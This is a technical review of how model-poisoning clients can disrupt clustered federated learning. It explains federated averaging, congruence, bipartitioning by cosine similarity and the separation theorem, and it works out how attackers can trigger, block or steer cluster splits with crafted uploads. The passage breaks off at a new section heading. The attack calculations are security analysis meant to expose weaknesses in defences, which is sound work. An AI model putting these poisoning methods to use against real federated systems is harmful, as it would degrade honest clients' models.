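# How model poisoning can break the clustering step in clustered federated learning

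## Federated learning, client clusters and poisoned uploads

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, sensors, hospitals or mobile-network base stations. A central server sends the clients a model, each client trains it on its own data, and the clients send back the changed parameters. Clustered federated learning is a variant for clients whose data differ too much for one shared model. It sorts the clients into groups with similar data, and each group trains its own model. In a model poisoning attack, a client uploads false parameters, which in ordinary federated learning damage the shared model. In the clustered variant, they can also change which clients train together, because the server often has only the uploads to sort them by.

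### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, and it runs in rounds. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, write a round as two formulas. At its start every client downloads the same parameters $\theta^t$. Client $i$ then trains on its own dataset $D_i$ by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long series of small corrections, each computed from a few examples. The difference between the parameters after and before this training is the client's update:

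$$\Delta\theta_i^{t+1} = \mathrm{SGD}(\theta^t, D_i) - \theta^t$$

The server collects the updates of all $m$ clients and adds their weighted average to the old parameters:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{n_1\,\Delta\theta_1^{t+1} + \dots + n_m\,\Delta\theta_m^{t+1}}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples in client $i$'s dataset, and the denominator is the total over all clients. Take a toy model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples. If their updates are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, the weighted average is +0.1 and the new value is 2.1. If the third client uploads −10 instead, the new value is −2.85. Nothing in the formula limits what one client can contribute. A client can also change its weight by misreporting the size of its dataset, because the server cannot inspect the data. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026)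 mentions an attack on federated news recommendation that manipulates sample sizes, among other things.

### When no single model fits

Suppose the clients hold images of handwritten digits. Group A labels them correctly, while group B swaps the labels "1" and "7". The expected label for an image of a one then depends on the group, but a single model receives only the image and can output only one label. If ones and sevens make up a fifth of the images and the groups are equally large, the best possible single model averages 90% accuracy, because every output on that fifth is wrong for one of the groups. Two separate models could reach 100%. If group A instead holds three quarters of the data, the weighted average favours A's labels, and a model that follows them entirely scores 100% on A and 80% on B.

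Sattler and colleagues used label swaps of this sort in their experiments, but the situation also arises without anyone tampering with labels. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues, 2026) simulates base stations that learn to choose a radio beam for a phone from a measurement of the radio channel. A phone in front of a straight row of antennas and a phone equally far behind it produce identical measurements, so the same input can call for different beams at different stations.

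The formal notion behind these cases is congruence. Let $R_i(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on data from client $i$'s distribution. Sattler and colleagues call a set of clients congruent if some parameter setting $\theta^*$ is at least as good as every nearby setting for all of them at the same time:

$$R_i(\theta^*) \le R_i(\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } \theta^*, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

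Clients are incongruent if no such setting exists. Incongruence can come from the swapped labels, but also from a model that is too small. For example, teenagers and elderly people write different text messages, and a language model with too few parameters may not be able to fit both groups, even though their messages never contradict each other. Congruence therefore depends on the clients, the model and the loss function, and a larger model can make incongruent clients congruent.

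Clients can also hold different data and still be congruent. Sattler and colleagues gave one client all the digits from 0 to 4 and another all the digits from 5 to 9, and trained them together for 1,000 rounds. The larger of the two clients' updates shrank towards zero, as expected when a single model suits both. With swapped labels, the larger update stopped shrinking and later grew.

Clustering divides incongruent clients into groups that are each congruent, then runs ordinary federated averaging within each group. The benefit depends heavily on the data. In one of Sattler and colleagues' tests, 20 clients shared the images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and fell into four groups, each with its own random permutation of all ten labels. A single model reached only about 20% accuracy, but accuracy rose to nearly 60% after the server separated the groups. This test was designed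 so that a single model could hardly succeed. In a milder test, each client held news articles on one of four topics and trained a model to predict the next word. Perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty for which lower is better, was about 42 with one model and below 36 with four.

Sattler and colleagues point out that separating congruent clients also typically lowers performance, because those clients no longer learn from each other's data. An attacker can therefore do harm either by bringing incongruent clients together or by keeping congruent ones apart.

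### How the groups are formed, and who has studied their security

Published methods find the groups in three main ways. In repeated bipartitioning, the server trains one model for all clients, splits the clients in two by the similarity of their updates, and keeps splitting any group whose members are still too dissimilar. In client-side selection, each client receives several cluster models and joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss on its own data. The standard example is the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA). In one-time clustering, the server groups the clients early and keeps those groups. FL+HC groups them by their early updates, while PACFL uses compact summaries of their data.

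*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2025) covers 130 peer-reviewed articles selected from the literature up to June 2025. Of these, 36 propose general-purpose methods that train several models for clients with different data. The survey classifies six of the 36 as clustering only once. Applied studies, for example in energy forecasting or transport, mostly group clients by metadata such as location or load profiles.

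Security has had little attention in this literature. The survey marks only three of the 36 methods as having a security or privacy mechanism, and two of those protect the privacy of honest clients. The third, proposed by Ghosh and colleagues in 2019, deals with Byzantine clients, which may upload anything, through fault or malice. It uses a trimmed form of k-means clustering that discards outlying uploads. Ben Ali and colleagues also argue that the standard security mechanisms of federated learning carry over directly, since clustering leaves the communication protocol unchanged, but this seems too optimistic for poisoning. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, attacked FL+HC and PACFL and concluded that existing Byzantine-robust defences are inadequate there.

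### The threat model

The usual threat model assumes, for convenience, that the server is honest, computing the clusters and averages correctly, and that every false input comes from a client. *EBS-CFL* (2025), a clustered scheme with encrypted uploads, also allows for a malicious server that runs the protective checks improperly to obtain an individual client's gradients, from which the client's update is computed. Such a server mainly threatens privacy. A dishonest server would make it pointless to analyze which clients end up in which cluster, since it could assign them as it pleased.

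Papers differ widely in the fraction of clients they assume to be malicious. *ProDiGy* (2025), a defence for ordinary federated learning, allows any fraction below half. Zhao, Wan and Guan report results with 20% in *ClusterGuard*, and Vo and colleagues go down to 0.1%. In a clustered system, a limit on the malicious fraction of the whole population does little to limit the fraction in any one cluster. For example, if 100 clients are split into ten clusters of ten and six clients are malicious, those six are 6% of the population but could make up 60% of one cluster.

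Assumptions about what attackers know vary just as widely. In *ProDiGy* they know the server's aggregation rule and see the honest clients' updates. Zhang and colleagues give them the global model and their own data but hide the aggregation rule. In *ClusterGuard* they cannot observe honest clients' models. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) criticise earlier attacks for requiring genuine clients' updates or training data, which a real attacker may not have. Vo and colleagues say that their attacks need no knowledge of the defence or of the honest clients. Assuming an all-knowing attacker is sensible when testing a defence, because a defence that withstands one should also withstand weaker attackers. It is a poor assumption for showing that an attack is practical, and results obtained with it need discounting.

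Most of these models also let the attackers collude. Collusion matters more than usual for clustering because a few coordinated false updates can resemble a group of clients with their own data distribution, while a single one may stand out. Zhang and colleagues let each attacker choose in every round whether to poison or to behave honestly to gain trust, so the number of false updates changes during training.

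In data poisoning, a client puts misleading examples into its training set and then trains as the protocol prescribes, so it can upload only what training on some dataset would produce. In model poisoning, the client falsifies the uploaded parameters directly and can choose any vector, including one that no dataset would yield. Sattler and colleagues treat adversaries who alter their data as one more case of incongruence, and on that view clustering might itself isolate them, since their updates would point away from everyone else's. The argument is weaker against model poisoning, because the attacker can pick an update for its effect on the grouping. If a method sorts clients by data summaries, a client can also falsify its summary without changing its training data or parameters.

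Attacks also differ in the damage they are meant to do. Untargeted attacks lower a model's overall accuracy, while targeted attacks make it produce wrong outputs for chosen inputs. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues focus on untargeted attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*, their systematic review of threat models for ordinary federated learning, because they consider these the attacks that matter for production systems. The attacks of Vo and colleagues are also untargeted.

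### Corrupting a model and corrupting a membership

A malicious client in a clustered system can join a cluster and degrade that cluster's model, which is ordinary model poisoning that affects fewer clients. It can also disrupt the clustering so that honest clients with dissimilar data end up in the same cluster. Each honest client still trains correctly on its own data, but the average of their updates fits none of them well.

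Vo and colleagues combine the two aims. Their attacks first cause the server to group clients with different data distributions. They then exploit and enlarge client drift, the tendency of each client's local training to move towards its own optimum and away from the group's average. A rule that limits the influence of extreme updates within a cluster may protect the cluster's model, but it cannot return a client to the right cluster, and once the membership is wrong, even honest updates disagree with each other. If the server clusters once and never revises the result, honest clients stay misplaced even after the malicious ones leave.

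### Measuring a failed clustering

The most direct measure is the misassignment rate, the share of honest clients in a cluster whose data distribution differs from their own. A cluster's distribution can be taken as that of the largest group among its honest members. Experimenters can compute the rate only if they created the groups themselves, because otherwise they don't know which clients belong together. Malicious clients are best left out, since it is unclear which cluster would be correct for them.

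The misassignment rate has a blind spot. If a server breaks up a group of congruent clients, every fragment is still uniform and nobody counts as misassigned, although all of them have lost training partners. The adjusted Rand index registers this error as well. It compares the true grouping with the one the server found, pair by pair. Let $T$ be the number of pairs of clients that belong together, $P$ the number the server put together, $S$ the number that are together in both groupings, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

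$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T + P) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{T \cdot P}{N}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ that chance alone would give for clusters of the same sizes. Perfect agreement scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. For six honest clients, three from group A and three from group B, $N$ is 15 and $T$ is 6, and the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Clusters the server found | Misassigned | $P$ | $S$ | $E$ | ARI |
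|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2, A3} and {B1, B2, B3} | 0 of 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| {A1, A2} and {A3, B1, B2, B3} | 1 of 6 | 7 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| {A1, A2, A3}, {B1, B2} and {B3} | 0 of 6 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| all six together | 3 of 6 | 15 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.00 |

The adjusted Rand index falls steeply in small populations, where one misplaced client out of six lowers it by two thirds. Few studies report it. Ben Ali and colleagues survey 36 methods and name four whose evaluations report either this index or cluster purity, which is one minus the misassignment rate as defined above. Most evaluations report average accuracy and don't examine the grouping itself. One of the four evaluations found that the methods with perfect purity also performed best. This gives reason to expect that disturbing the grouping does harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a given disturbance does.

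The other measures describe the harm to clients. A client's accuracy loss is its accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy in the same run with the attack. A victim client is an honest client whose model gets worse because of the attack, and the share of victims depends on how large a loss counts. In the second row of the table, suppose that B's clients have swapped "1" and "7" and that the mixed cluster's model follows their labels. In the ideal case, A3 drops from 100% to 80% and no other client loses accuracy, so one client in six is a victim, provided the threshold is at most 20 points. Vo and colleagues report that their attacks victimised up to 54% of clients and caused accuracy losses of up to 48%, though these maxima may come from different experiments.

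Cluster membership and model accuracy have to be measured separately, because either can get worse without the other. A poisoned cluster model can lower accuracy even when every honest client is in the right cluster, and clients moved to the wrong cluster may lose almost no accuracy if the two clusters are nearly identical.

### Two things with similar names

Many defences for ordinary federated learning also cluster updates, but they do so to find attackers while training a single global model. In a common version, the server divides the updates into two clusters with k-means and trusts the larger one. Zhang and colleagues describe two problems with this method. In a round without an attack, it discards honest updates, and when attackers are in the majority, the server trusts their cluster. Density-based clustering avoids fixing the number of clusters in advance, but scattered honest updates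 can look like outliers while carefully made false ones form a dense group. *EnCAgg* itself relies on reference updates from a few clients that the server knows to be honest. All of these defences treat a small group of updates far from the rest as a sign of attack. In clustered federated learning, such a pattern is a reason to give the group its own model, so applying one of these defences before the clustering step may remove the clients that clustering is supposed to serve.

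Other schemes group clients for encrypted aggregation. In *ClusterGuard*, the server sees only each group's combined update. The scheme assigns clients to groups with a verifiable random function, which produces a random number and a proof that others can check, so neither the clients nor the server can steer the assignment. The groups do not depend on the clients' data, and the result is again one global model. Zhao and colleagues assume there are fewer malicious clients than groups, which guarantees at least one group without any, and they filter the group totals by length and direction. An attacker who disturbs these groups has no specialised model to target and cannot cause other clients to receive the wrong one.

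A system can still combine encryption with genuine clustering, though with some difficulty. Isaksson and colleagues note that clustering on the server needs access to individual gradients and so conflicts with standard secure aggregation, which reveals only sums. *EBS-CFL* combines clustering with secure aggregation by letting each client pick the cluster model with the lowest loss and upload an encoded gradient. Its threat model includes clients that alter the encoded gradient or generate it incorrectly to get past the server's checks.

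## How repeated bipartitioning groups clients

In repeated bipartitioning, the server waits until the shared model stops changing and then checks whether individual clients still upload large updates. It splits the clients into two groups only if they do, and later applies the same check to each new group. With $k$ different data distributions, $k-1$ correct splits are enough to separate them all. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Sattler and colleagues stress that the server does not have to know $k$ in advance.

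### Why the updates of two groups end up opposed

Suppose all clients are honest and belong to two groups with expected losses $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose also that each client has so much data that its own loss equals the expected loss of its group. Federated averaging then minimises

$$F(\theta) = a_1 R_1(\theta) + a_2 R_2(\theta)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two groups' shares of all training examples. Under standard assumptions, training converges to a stationary point $\theta^*$, at which the gradient of $F$ is zero:

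$$a_1 \nabla R_1(\theta^*) + a_2 \nabla R_2(\theta^*) = 0$$

If both gradients are zero, the model suits both groups and they are congruent. Otherwise

$$\nabla R_1(\theta^*) = -\frac{a_2}{a_1}\,\nabla R_2(\theta^*) \neq 0$$

and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A client's update runs roughly against its gradient, so the updates are opposed as well. The cosine similarity is therefore 1 for two clients from the same group and −1 for two clients from different groups.

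A model with two parameters shows why the server has to wait for convergence. Let $R_1$ be half the squared distance of $\theta$ from (0, 0) and $R_2$ half the squared distance from (4, 0), and let group 1 hold three quarters of the data. At $\theta$ = (1, 3) the gradients are (1, 3) and (−3, 3). Their cosine similarity is positive (0.45) because both losses fall when the second parameter shrinks. The weighted average of the gradients is (0, 3), so training lowers the second parameter and leaves the first unchanged until $\theta$ reaches (1, 0). There the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 0), with similarity −1, because training has already made the change the groups agreed on and only their disagreement remains. The smaller group has the longer gradient because the weighted gradients cancel at this point and the other group has three times as much data.

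With three or more groups, the weighted gradients still sum to zero but need not point in opposite directions. For example, three groups of equal size can have gradients 120° apart, so any two have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

### When the server attempts a split

For a cluster $c$ with $|c|$ clients, the server attempts a split only if two conditions hold in the same round:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \Delta\theta_i\Big\| < \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{i \in c} \|\Delta\theta_i\| > \varepsilon_2$$

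The first condition is that the average update is short, so joint training has stalled. The second is that at least one client would still change the model considerably if it trained alone. Neither is enough by itself. In the two-client test of Sattler and colleagues, the average update shrank towards zero even with swapped labels. Their theory weights the average by dataset size, while the written protocol uses an unweighted average. The two averages are the same when all clients hold equal amounts of data, as they did in the 2019 clustering experiments.

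Someone has to choose the thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and suitable values depend on the model and the data. Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, re-implemented the method and found the recommended way of setting them impractical, because it would have meant running every experiment twice, first to measure the updates and then to cluster. They instead estimated the values from centralised training, with a small search where necessary. This gave $\varepsilon_1 = 0.35$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1.00$ for two easy image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FMNIST (items of clothing), but no usable values for three harder ones.

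### Choosing the split by merging

Once both conditions hold, the server computes the cosine similarity $\alpha_{i,j}$ for every pair of clients in the cluster. It then looks for the two groups $c_1$ and $c_2$ whose most similar pair of clients from opposite sides is as dissimilar as possible:

$$c_1, c_2 = \arg\min_{c_1 \cup c_2 = c}\ \Big(\max_{i \in c_1,\, j \in c_2} \alpha_{i,j}\Big)$$

Twenty clients can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, so trying every split quickly becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. Sattler and colleagues give a much faster procedure. It starts with each client in its own cluster and goes through pairs of clients from most to least similar. If a pair's clients are in different clusters, it merges those clusters. It stops when two clusters remain.

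This is single-linkage clustering, a standard method that measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of members. According to lecture slides from Pomona College, it is nearly identical to Kruskal's algorithm, which connects a set of points with the smallest total length by adding the shortest links first. The slides also give a theorem that single linkage finds the clusters with the largest possible spacing, where spacing is the distance between the closest two points in different clusters. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, maximizing the spacing minimizes the highest similarity between any two clients on opposite sides of the split.

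No other split can do better than the procedure's. Any other split must separate two clients that the procedure placed together. A chain of merged pairs connects these two clients, so the other split must separate at least one merged pair. The procedure goes through pairs from most to least similar, so that pair is at least as similar as any pair across the procedure's own split.

The example below gives the similarities between six clients, three from group A and three from group B. The server has these similarities but not the group letters.

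| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.84 |
| **A2** | 0.94 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| **A3** | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| **B1** | −0.98 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| **B2** | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.82 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **B3** | −0.84 | −0.97 | −0.96 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1 |

The merges run as follows.

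1. B2 and B3 have the highest similarity, 0.95, and form a cluster.
2. A1 and A2 follow at 0.94.
3. B1 and B2 have 0.91, so B1 joins B2 and B3.
4. A2 and A3 have 0.87, so A3 joins A1 and A2. Two clusters remain and the procedure stops.

A3 and B1 are the most similar pair across the split, with a similarity of −0.50. Moving A3 to the other side would raise the highest similarity across the split to 0.87, because it would separate A3 from A2.

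The procedure never uses the similarity between A1 and A3, which is only 0.64. It groups them because each is close to A2. Single linkage is known to form such chains, in which members at opposite ends can have little in common. A false upload placed between two groups can complete a chain that joins them.

### The acceptance test

The merging procedure always returns two groups, even if all the clients have the same data distribution. The server therefore needs grounds for rejecting a proposed split, and Sattler and colleagues derive them from sampling noise. A client computes its gradient from a limited number of examples, so the result differs somewhat from the true gradient of its group. Let $r_i$ be client $i$'s loss on its own data and $R_{I(i)}$ the expected loss of its group. The relative noise is

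$$\gamma_i = \frac{\|\nabla r_i(\theta^*) - \nabla R_{I(i)}(\theta^*)\|}{\|\nabla R_{I(i)}(\theta^*)\|}$$

A relative noise of 0.5 can turn a gradient by at most 30°, because the sine of 30° is 0.5. Two clients from the same group can then be at most 60° apart, which is a similarity of 0.5. In general, if no client's noise exceeds $\gamma_{max}$, the similarity within a group cannot fall below $1 - 2\gamma_{max}^2$. If even the most similar pair across the proposed split is below this floor, the split has not separated any two clients from the same group. Rearranging gives the acceptance test:

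$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \alpha_{cross}^{max}}{2}} > \gamma_{max}$$

where $\alpha_{cross}^{max}$ is the highest similarity across the split. For the six clients above, the left side is 0.87, so the server accepts the split for any $\gamma_{max}$ below that. If the highest similarity across the split were 0.9, the left side would be 0.22 and a server with $\gamma_{max}$ set to 0.5 would reject it.

The server cannot measure $\gamma_{max}$ because it does not know the true gradients. Its value is an assumption about the clients' data, made beforehand.

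The acceptance test is also weaker than it looks when a cluster is already pure. At the stationary point of such a cluster, the remaining updates are mostly noise and average to roughly zero, so they cannot all point the same way. If 20 updates of equal length sum to zero and are all equally similar to each other, every pair has a similarity of −1/19. The left side of the test is then about 0.73, and the split passes for many plausible settings of $\gamma_{max}$. This is consistent with the derivation, because the true gradient in a pure cluster is close to zero, which makes the relative noise very large. The server therefore has to rely on the threshold $\varepsilon_2$, rather than the acceptance test, to avoid separating clients that belong together.

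After an accepted split, each group continues training from the joint model's parameters. The server can record the splits as a tree and use it to place clients that join later. The published protocol has no step for merging clusters or moving clients between them, so a wrong split stays in place. Sattler and colleagues note that the server could return to the joint model if performance drops after a split, and on this basis they claim that the method never does worse than ordinary federated learning. But the published protocol doesn't include this check, which would require test results that the server would normally have to get from the clients.

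### The separation theorem

The acceptance test uses a cross similarity that the server has measured, whereas the separation theorem bounds the similarities beforehand from the number of distributions and the noise. By the theorem, there is always a way to split the clients in two at a stationary point so that updates across the split are dissimilar, while updates from clients with the same distribution are similar. Both bounds get weaker as the noise grows, and the bound on similarity across the split also gets weaker with more distributions.

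Its first step concerns the true gradients of the $k$ distributions, whose weighted sum is zero. These gradients can always be divided into two sets so that every gradient in one set is at least 180°/($k-1$) away from every gradient in the other. If they couldn't, $k-1$ links, each shorter than that angle, would connect all $k$ directions, and the total length of the links would be less than 180°. The directions would then all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, so the weighted sum of the gradients could not be zero. For models with more than two parameters, the proof published by Sattler and colleagues instead projects the gradients onto a plane and assumes that this never reduces the angles between them, which is not true in general. The bound still holds because the argument with links works in any number of dimensions.

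The second step adds the noise, which can turn updates from the two sides towards each other. If no client's relative noise exceeds $\gamma$, the theorem's inequalities simplify to

$$\alpha_{cross}^{max} \le \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{k-1}\Big) H + \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{k-1}\Big)\sqrt{1 - H^2}, \qquad \alpha_{intra}^{min} \ge H, \qquad H = 1 - 2\gamma^2$$

provided that $H$ is at least $\cos(\pi/(k-1))$. Here $\alpha_{cross}^{max}$ belongs to the best split, and $\alpha_{intra}^{min}$ is the lowest similarity between two clients with the same distribution. A correct split is certain if

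$$\alpha_{intra}^{min} > \alpha_{cross}^{max}$$

because then no pair across the split can share a distribution. "Correct" has a limited meaning here: clients with the same distribution stay together, but one side may still contain several distributions that later splits have to separate. Solving the inequalities for $\gamma$ shows how fast the guarantee shrinks.

| Distributions in the cluster | Guaranteed angle without noise | Relative noise must stay below |
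|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0.71 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.38 |
| 4 | 60° | 0.26 |
| 10 | 20° | 0.09 |

These limits are set by the worst possible noise. Sattler and colleagues also simulated random gradients and random noise in 100 dimensions, with three clients per distribution. The split was almost always correct, even when there were more than ten distributions and the noise was longer than the true gradient. In many dimensions, random noise rarely points in the one direction that would confuse two groups. The simulation is good evidence about honest clients with small datasets, but an attacker who chooses the direction of an upload is closer to the worst case.

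The difference between the two similarities is the separation gap:

$$g(\alpha) = \alpha_{intra}^{min} - \alpha_{cross}^{max}$$

For the six clients in the worked example, the gap is 0.64 − (−0.50) = 1.14. Like the misassignment rate, it can be computed only if the true groups are known. A positive gap guarantees a correct split. Sattler and colleagues write "if and only if", but they prove only that a positive gap is sufficient, and a split can be correct without one. For example, suppose four clients from one group have updates at 0°, 40°, 80° and 120° in a plane, and one client from another group has an update at 230°. Single linkage joins the first four, because neighboring updates are 40° apart, and correctly separates the fifth. Yet the lowest similarity within the group is −0.50 and the highest across the split is −0.34, so the gap is −0.16.

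Zuziak and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested a related measure, which compares all pairs from different groups with all pairs from the same group. This measure was positive in 25 of their 40 test scenarios, and other clustering methods still recovered the groups in some of the remaining 15. A negative gap after an attack would therefore mean that the guarantee no longer holds, but the split could still be correct, so the clusters themselves would have to be checked.

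### What the guarantee assumes about every upload

The theorem assumes that each client's data comes from one of the $k$ distributions and that the client uploads the gradient of its loss on that data. It also assumes that the noise in each upload is smaller in norm than the true gradient, which implies that the joint model is not already at a stationary point of any group's loss. Finally, it assumes that training has reached a stationary point of the clients' combined loss, as represented by their uploads.

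The assumption about noise has to hold for every client, because $\alpha_{intra}^{min}$ and $\alpha_{cross}^{max}$ each depend on one extreme pair of clients. An upload unrelated to the client's data does not satisfy the assumption, and the server cannot verify it from the upload alone. An optional privacy measure in the protocol makes inspection even harder. The clients agree on a secret random order for the parameters and rearrange their updates to match. This preserves lengths and cosine similarities, so the server can still cluster the clients, but it cannot match the values in an update to parameters.

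The theorem is about gradients, but even honest clients upload updates, which are the result of many small training steps. Sattler and colleagues argue that an update points in nearly the same direction as the gradient when the learning rate is low and the loss is smooth. Their experiments supported using updates instead of gradients, because updates separated the groups better.

### The 2019 experiments

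The main tests used 20 clients in four groups, and each group had a different pair of labels swapped. Every client held a random, equal-sized share of the images. In each round, it trained a convolutional network, a standard type of model for images, for three passes over its data.

Sattler and colleagues first varied the amount of data per client and measured the separation gap after 50 rounds. The gap was positive once each client had about 20 images on MNIST or about 500 on CIFAR-10. They then gave each client 100 images for MNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10 and measured the gap after every round. About 10 rounds were enough for a correct split on both datasets, and the gap kept growing after that.

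The similarities first separate the groups after 10 rounds, which is earlier than the protocol would normally act on them. In the test with randomly permuted CIFAR-10 labels, the splits came after 50, 100 and 150 rounds. The first split separated one group, whose accuracy immediately rose by 25 percent, while the other three groups stayed together until the later splits. On the news articles, the splits came after 30, 60 and 90 rounds. In the CIFAR-10 test, the separation gap fell below zero in every final cluster, which Sattler and colleagues take as a sign that clustering is complete. However, a cluster with only one distribution cannot have a positive gap, because the lowest similarity among all pairs cannot exceed the highest among some of them.

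These are early results on small networks, with few clients and equal amounts of data, and later tests have been less favourable.

### Less convenient data

Zuziak and colleagues tested their re-implementation with 15 and 30 clients on five image datasets. On MNIST and FMNIST, its adjusted Rand index was between 0.17 and 0.57. On CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST and BloodMNIST, it made no split in any of the 24 scenarios. The scores on MNIST and FMNIST are low partly because the index is averaged over the first 50 rounds. The re-implementation kept a minimum waiting period from the original code, and the rounds before the first split count as failures. But where the groups shared some labels, the index was mostly far below the purity score, which was 0.57 throughout. This suggests that the server found pure clusters but divided the groups into too many of them.

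The failure to split on the three harder datasets is more difficult to interpret, because the threshold search found no usable values for them. The groups also differed only in which labels they held and how often each occurred, so one model might have fitted them all, and the method is designed to leave such clients together. A single network trained centrally reached about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In federated training, though, the shared model had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.24, against 0.65 for models from the best clustering methods. Clustering can apparently help clients even when a single good model exists, if federated averaging does not produce that model.

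The 2019 experiments also left out unequal amounts of data. *A Robust Clustered Federated Learning Approach for Non-IID Data with Quantity Skew* (Ben Ali, Peninou and Megdiche, 2025) compared giving 100 clients 50 images per label each with giving them amounts that ranged from 5 to 200. A method labeled "CFL" had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.68 with equal amounts and 0.37 when the amounts differed within each group. The label is misleading because this version clusters once with k-means and is given the correct number of clusters in advance, so the drop does not measure how bipartitioning performs. It shows that similarities between uploaded models become less reliable when some clients have little data. The separation theorem gives reason to expect the same problem for bipartitioning, since small datasets produce noisy gradients and the noisiest client determines whether the guarantee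 holds.

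## How false uploads disturb a split

A false upload can affect bipartitioning in three ways. It counts toward the average and the maximum that the server uses to decide whether to attempt a split, it shifts the point at which training settles, and it is included in the merging that forms the two groups. An attacker can use any of these to cause a wrong split or prevent a right one.

A limited search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no experiments that attack bipartitioning directly. Vo and colleagues, whose attacks target one-time clustering, write that the robustness of clustered schemes "remains largely unexplored". *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) adds protection against Byzantine clients to IFCA, a different method in which clients choose their own cluster. Most of the numbers below are therefore calculated from idealised updates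 using the published bipartitioning protocol. They illustrate what an attacker could do but don't measure how often an attack would succeed on real data.

### Triggering a split, or blocking it

The server attempts a split if the average update is shorter than $\varepsilon_1$ and at least one update is longer than $\varepsilon_2$. In an example with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.4$, $\varepsilon_2 = 1.6$ and 20 equally weighted clients, 19 are honest and congruent. Training has settled, so their updates are all shorter than 1.6 and add up to zero. Without an attack, the server rightly leaves them together.

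The twentieth client now uploads a vector of length $L$, so the average update has length $L/20$ and the longest has length $L$. If $L$ is between 1.6 and 8, both conditions hold and the server tries to split a group that it should leave alone. If $L$ is above 8, the average is too long and the server doesn't attempt a split, even if the honest clients should be split.

To keep blocking the split, the attacker has to change the direction of its upload from round to round. If it uploads the same vector every time, the model drifts until the honest clients' updates cancel that vector and the average update returns to zero. Alternating between two opposite directions avoids this, because the honest clients' correction for one upload points the same way as the attacker's next upload, which makes the average longer.

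Blocking a split takes a longer upload as the number of clients grows, but triggering one does not. With 100 clients, a lone attacker needs an upload longer than 40 to keep the average above 0.4, while an upload just over 1.6 still satisfies the condition on the longest update. Several attackers can block a split with shorter uploads. If five of 20 clients upload the same vector, its length only needs to be just over 1.6.

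These figures assume that the server takes an unweighted average, as in the written protocol. If the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, an attacker can also lie about how much data it has. A client that claims to hold half of all examples can block a split with an upload of length just over 0.8, which is no longer than an ordinary upload.

When an attacker triggers a split among congruent clients, the split can isolate an honest client instead of the attacker. Suppose the 19 honest updates are pure noise of equal length and equally similar to each other. Since they sum to zero, every pair has a similarity of −1/18, or about −0.06. A false upload in a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them, as random directions nearly always are in a model with many parameters. Its similarity to each honest update is therefore about 0, slightly higher than the similarity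 between two honest updates. As a result, the merging procedure attaches honest clients to the attacker one after another and stops with one honest client left over. The acceptance quantity, $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_{cross}^{max})/2}$, is about 0.71, so the server accepts the split if $\gamma_{max}$ is, say, 0.5.

This result no longer holds if the honest updates still share even a slight common direction. They are then more similar to each other than to the attacker's update, so the split isolates the attacker.

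Two colluding attackers can do better if they know the honest updates. Suppose 18 honest clients send updates of equal length that again sum to zero and are equally similar to each other. One attacker uploads the sum of any nine honest updates, and the other uploads the sum of the remaining nine. The two uploads are exactly opposite, so they cancel in the average however long the attackers make them. Each upload has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{17}$, or 0.24, to the nine honest updates in its sum and −0.24 to the others, while two honest updates have a similarity of about −0.06. The merging procedure therefore collects nine honest clients around each attacker and stops with two clusters of ten, for which the acceptance quantity is 0.73.

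The attackers have then split a congruent group in half along a line they chose. No honest client counts as misassigned, because the honest clients in each half share one distribution, but the adjusted Rand index of the honest clients falls from 1 to 0. Each half still contains an attacker.

An attacker needs to cause a false split only once, because the protocol never merges clusters back together, but must keep interfering to block a split, because the server repeats its check every round. The fallback to the joint model that Sattler and colleagues suggest could undo some false splits, but it would normally rely on test results from the clients, which an attacker can also falsify.

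An attacker can also try to force a split before training has settled, by cancelling the honest average. If the average of 19 honest updates has length 1, a single upload in the opposite direction with a length between 11 and 27 brings the length of the overall average below 0.4. This mostly backfires because the honest clients still largely agree at that stage, so the opposing upload is the least similar and the server splits off the attacker.

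### Moving the point where training settles

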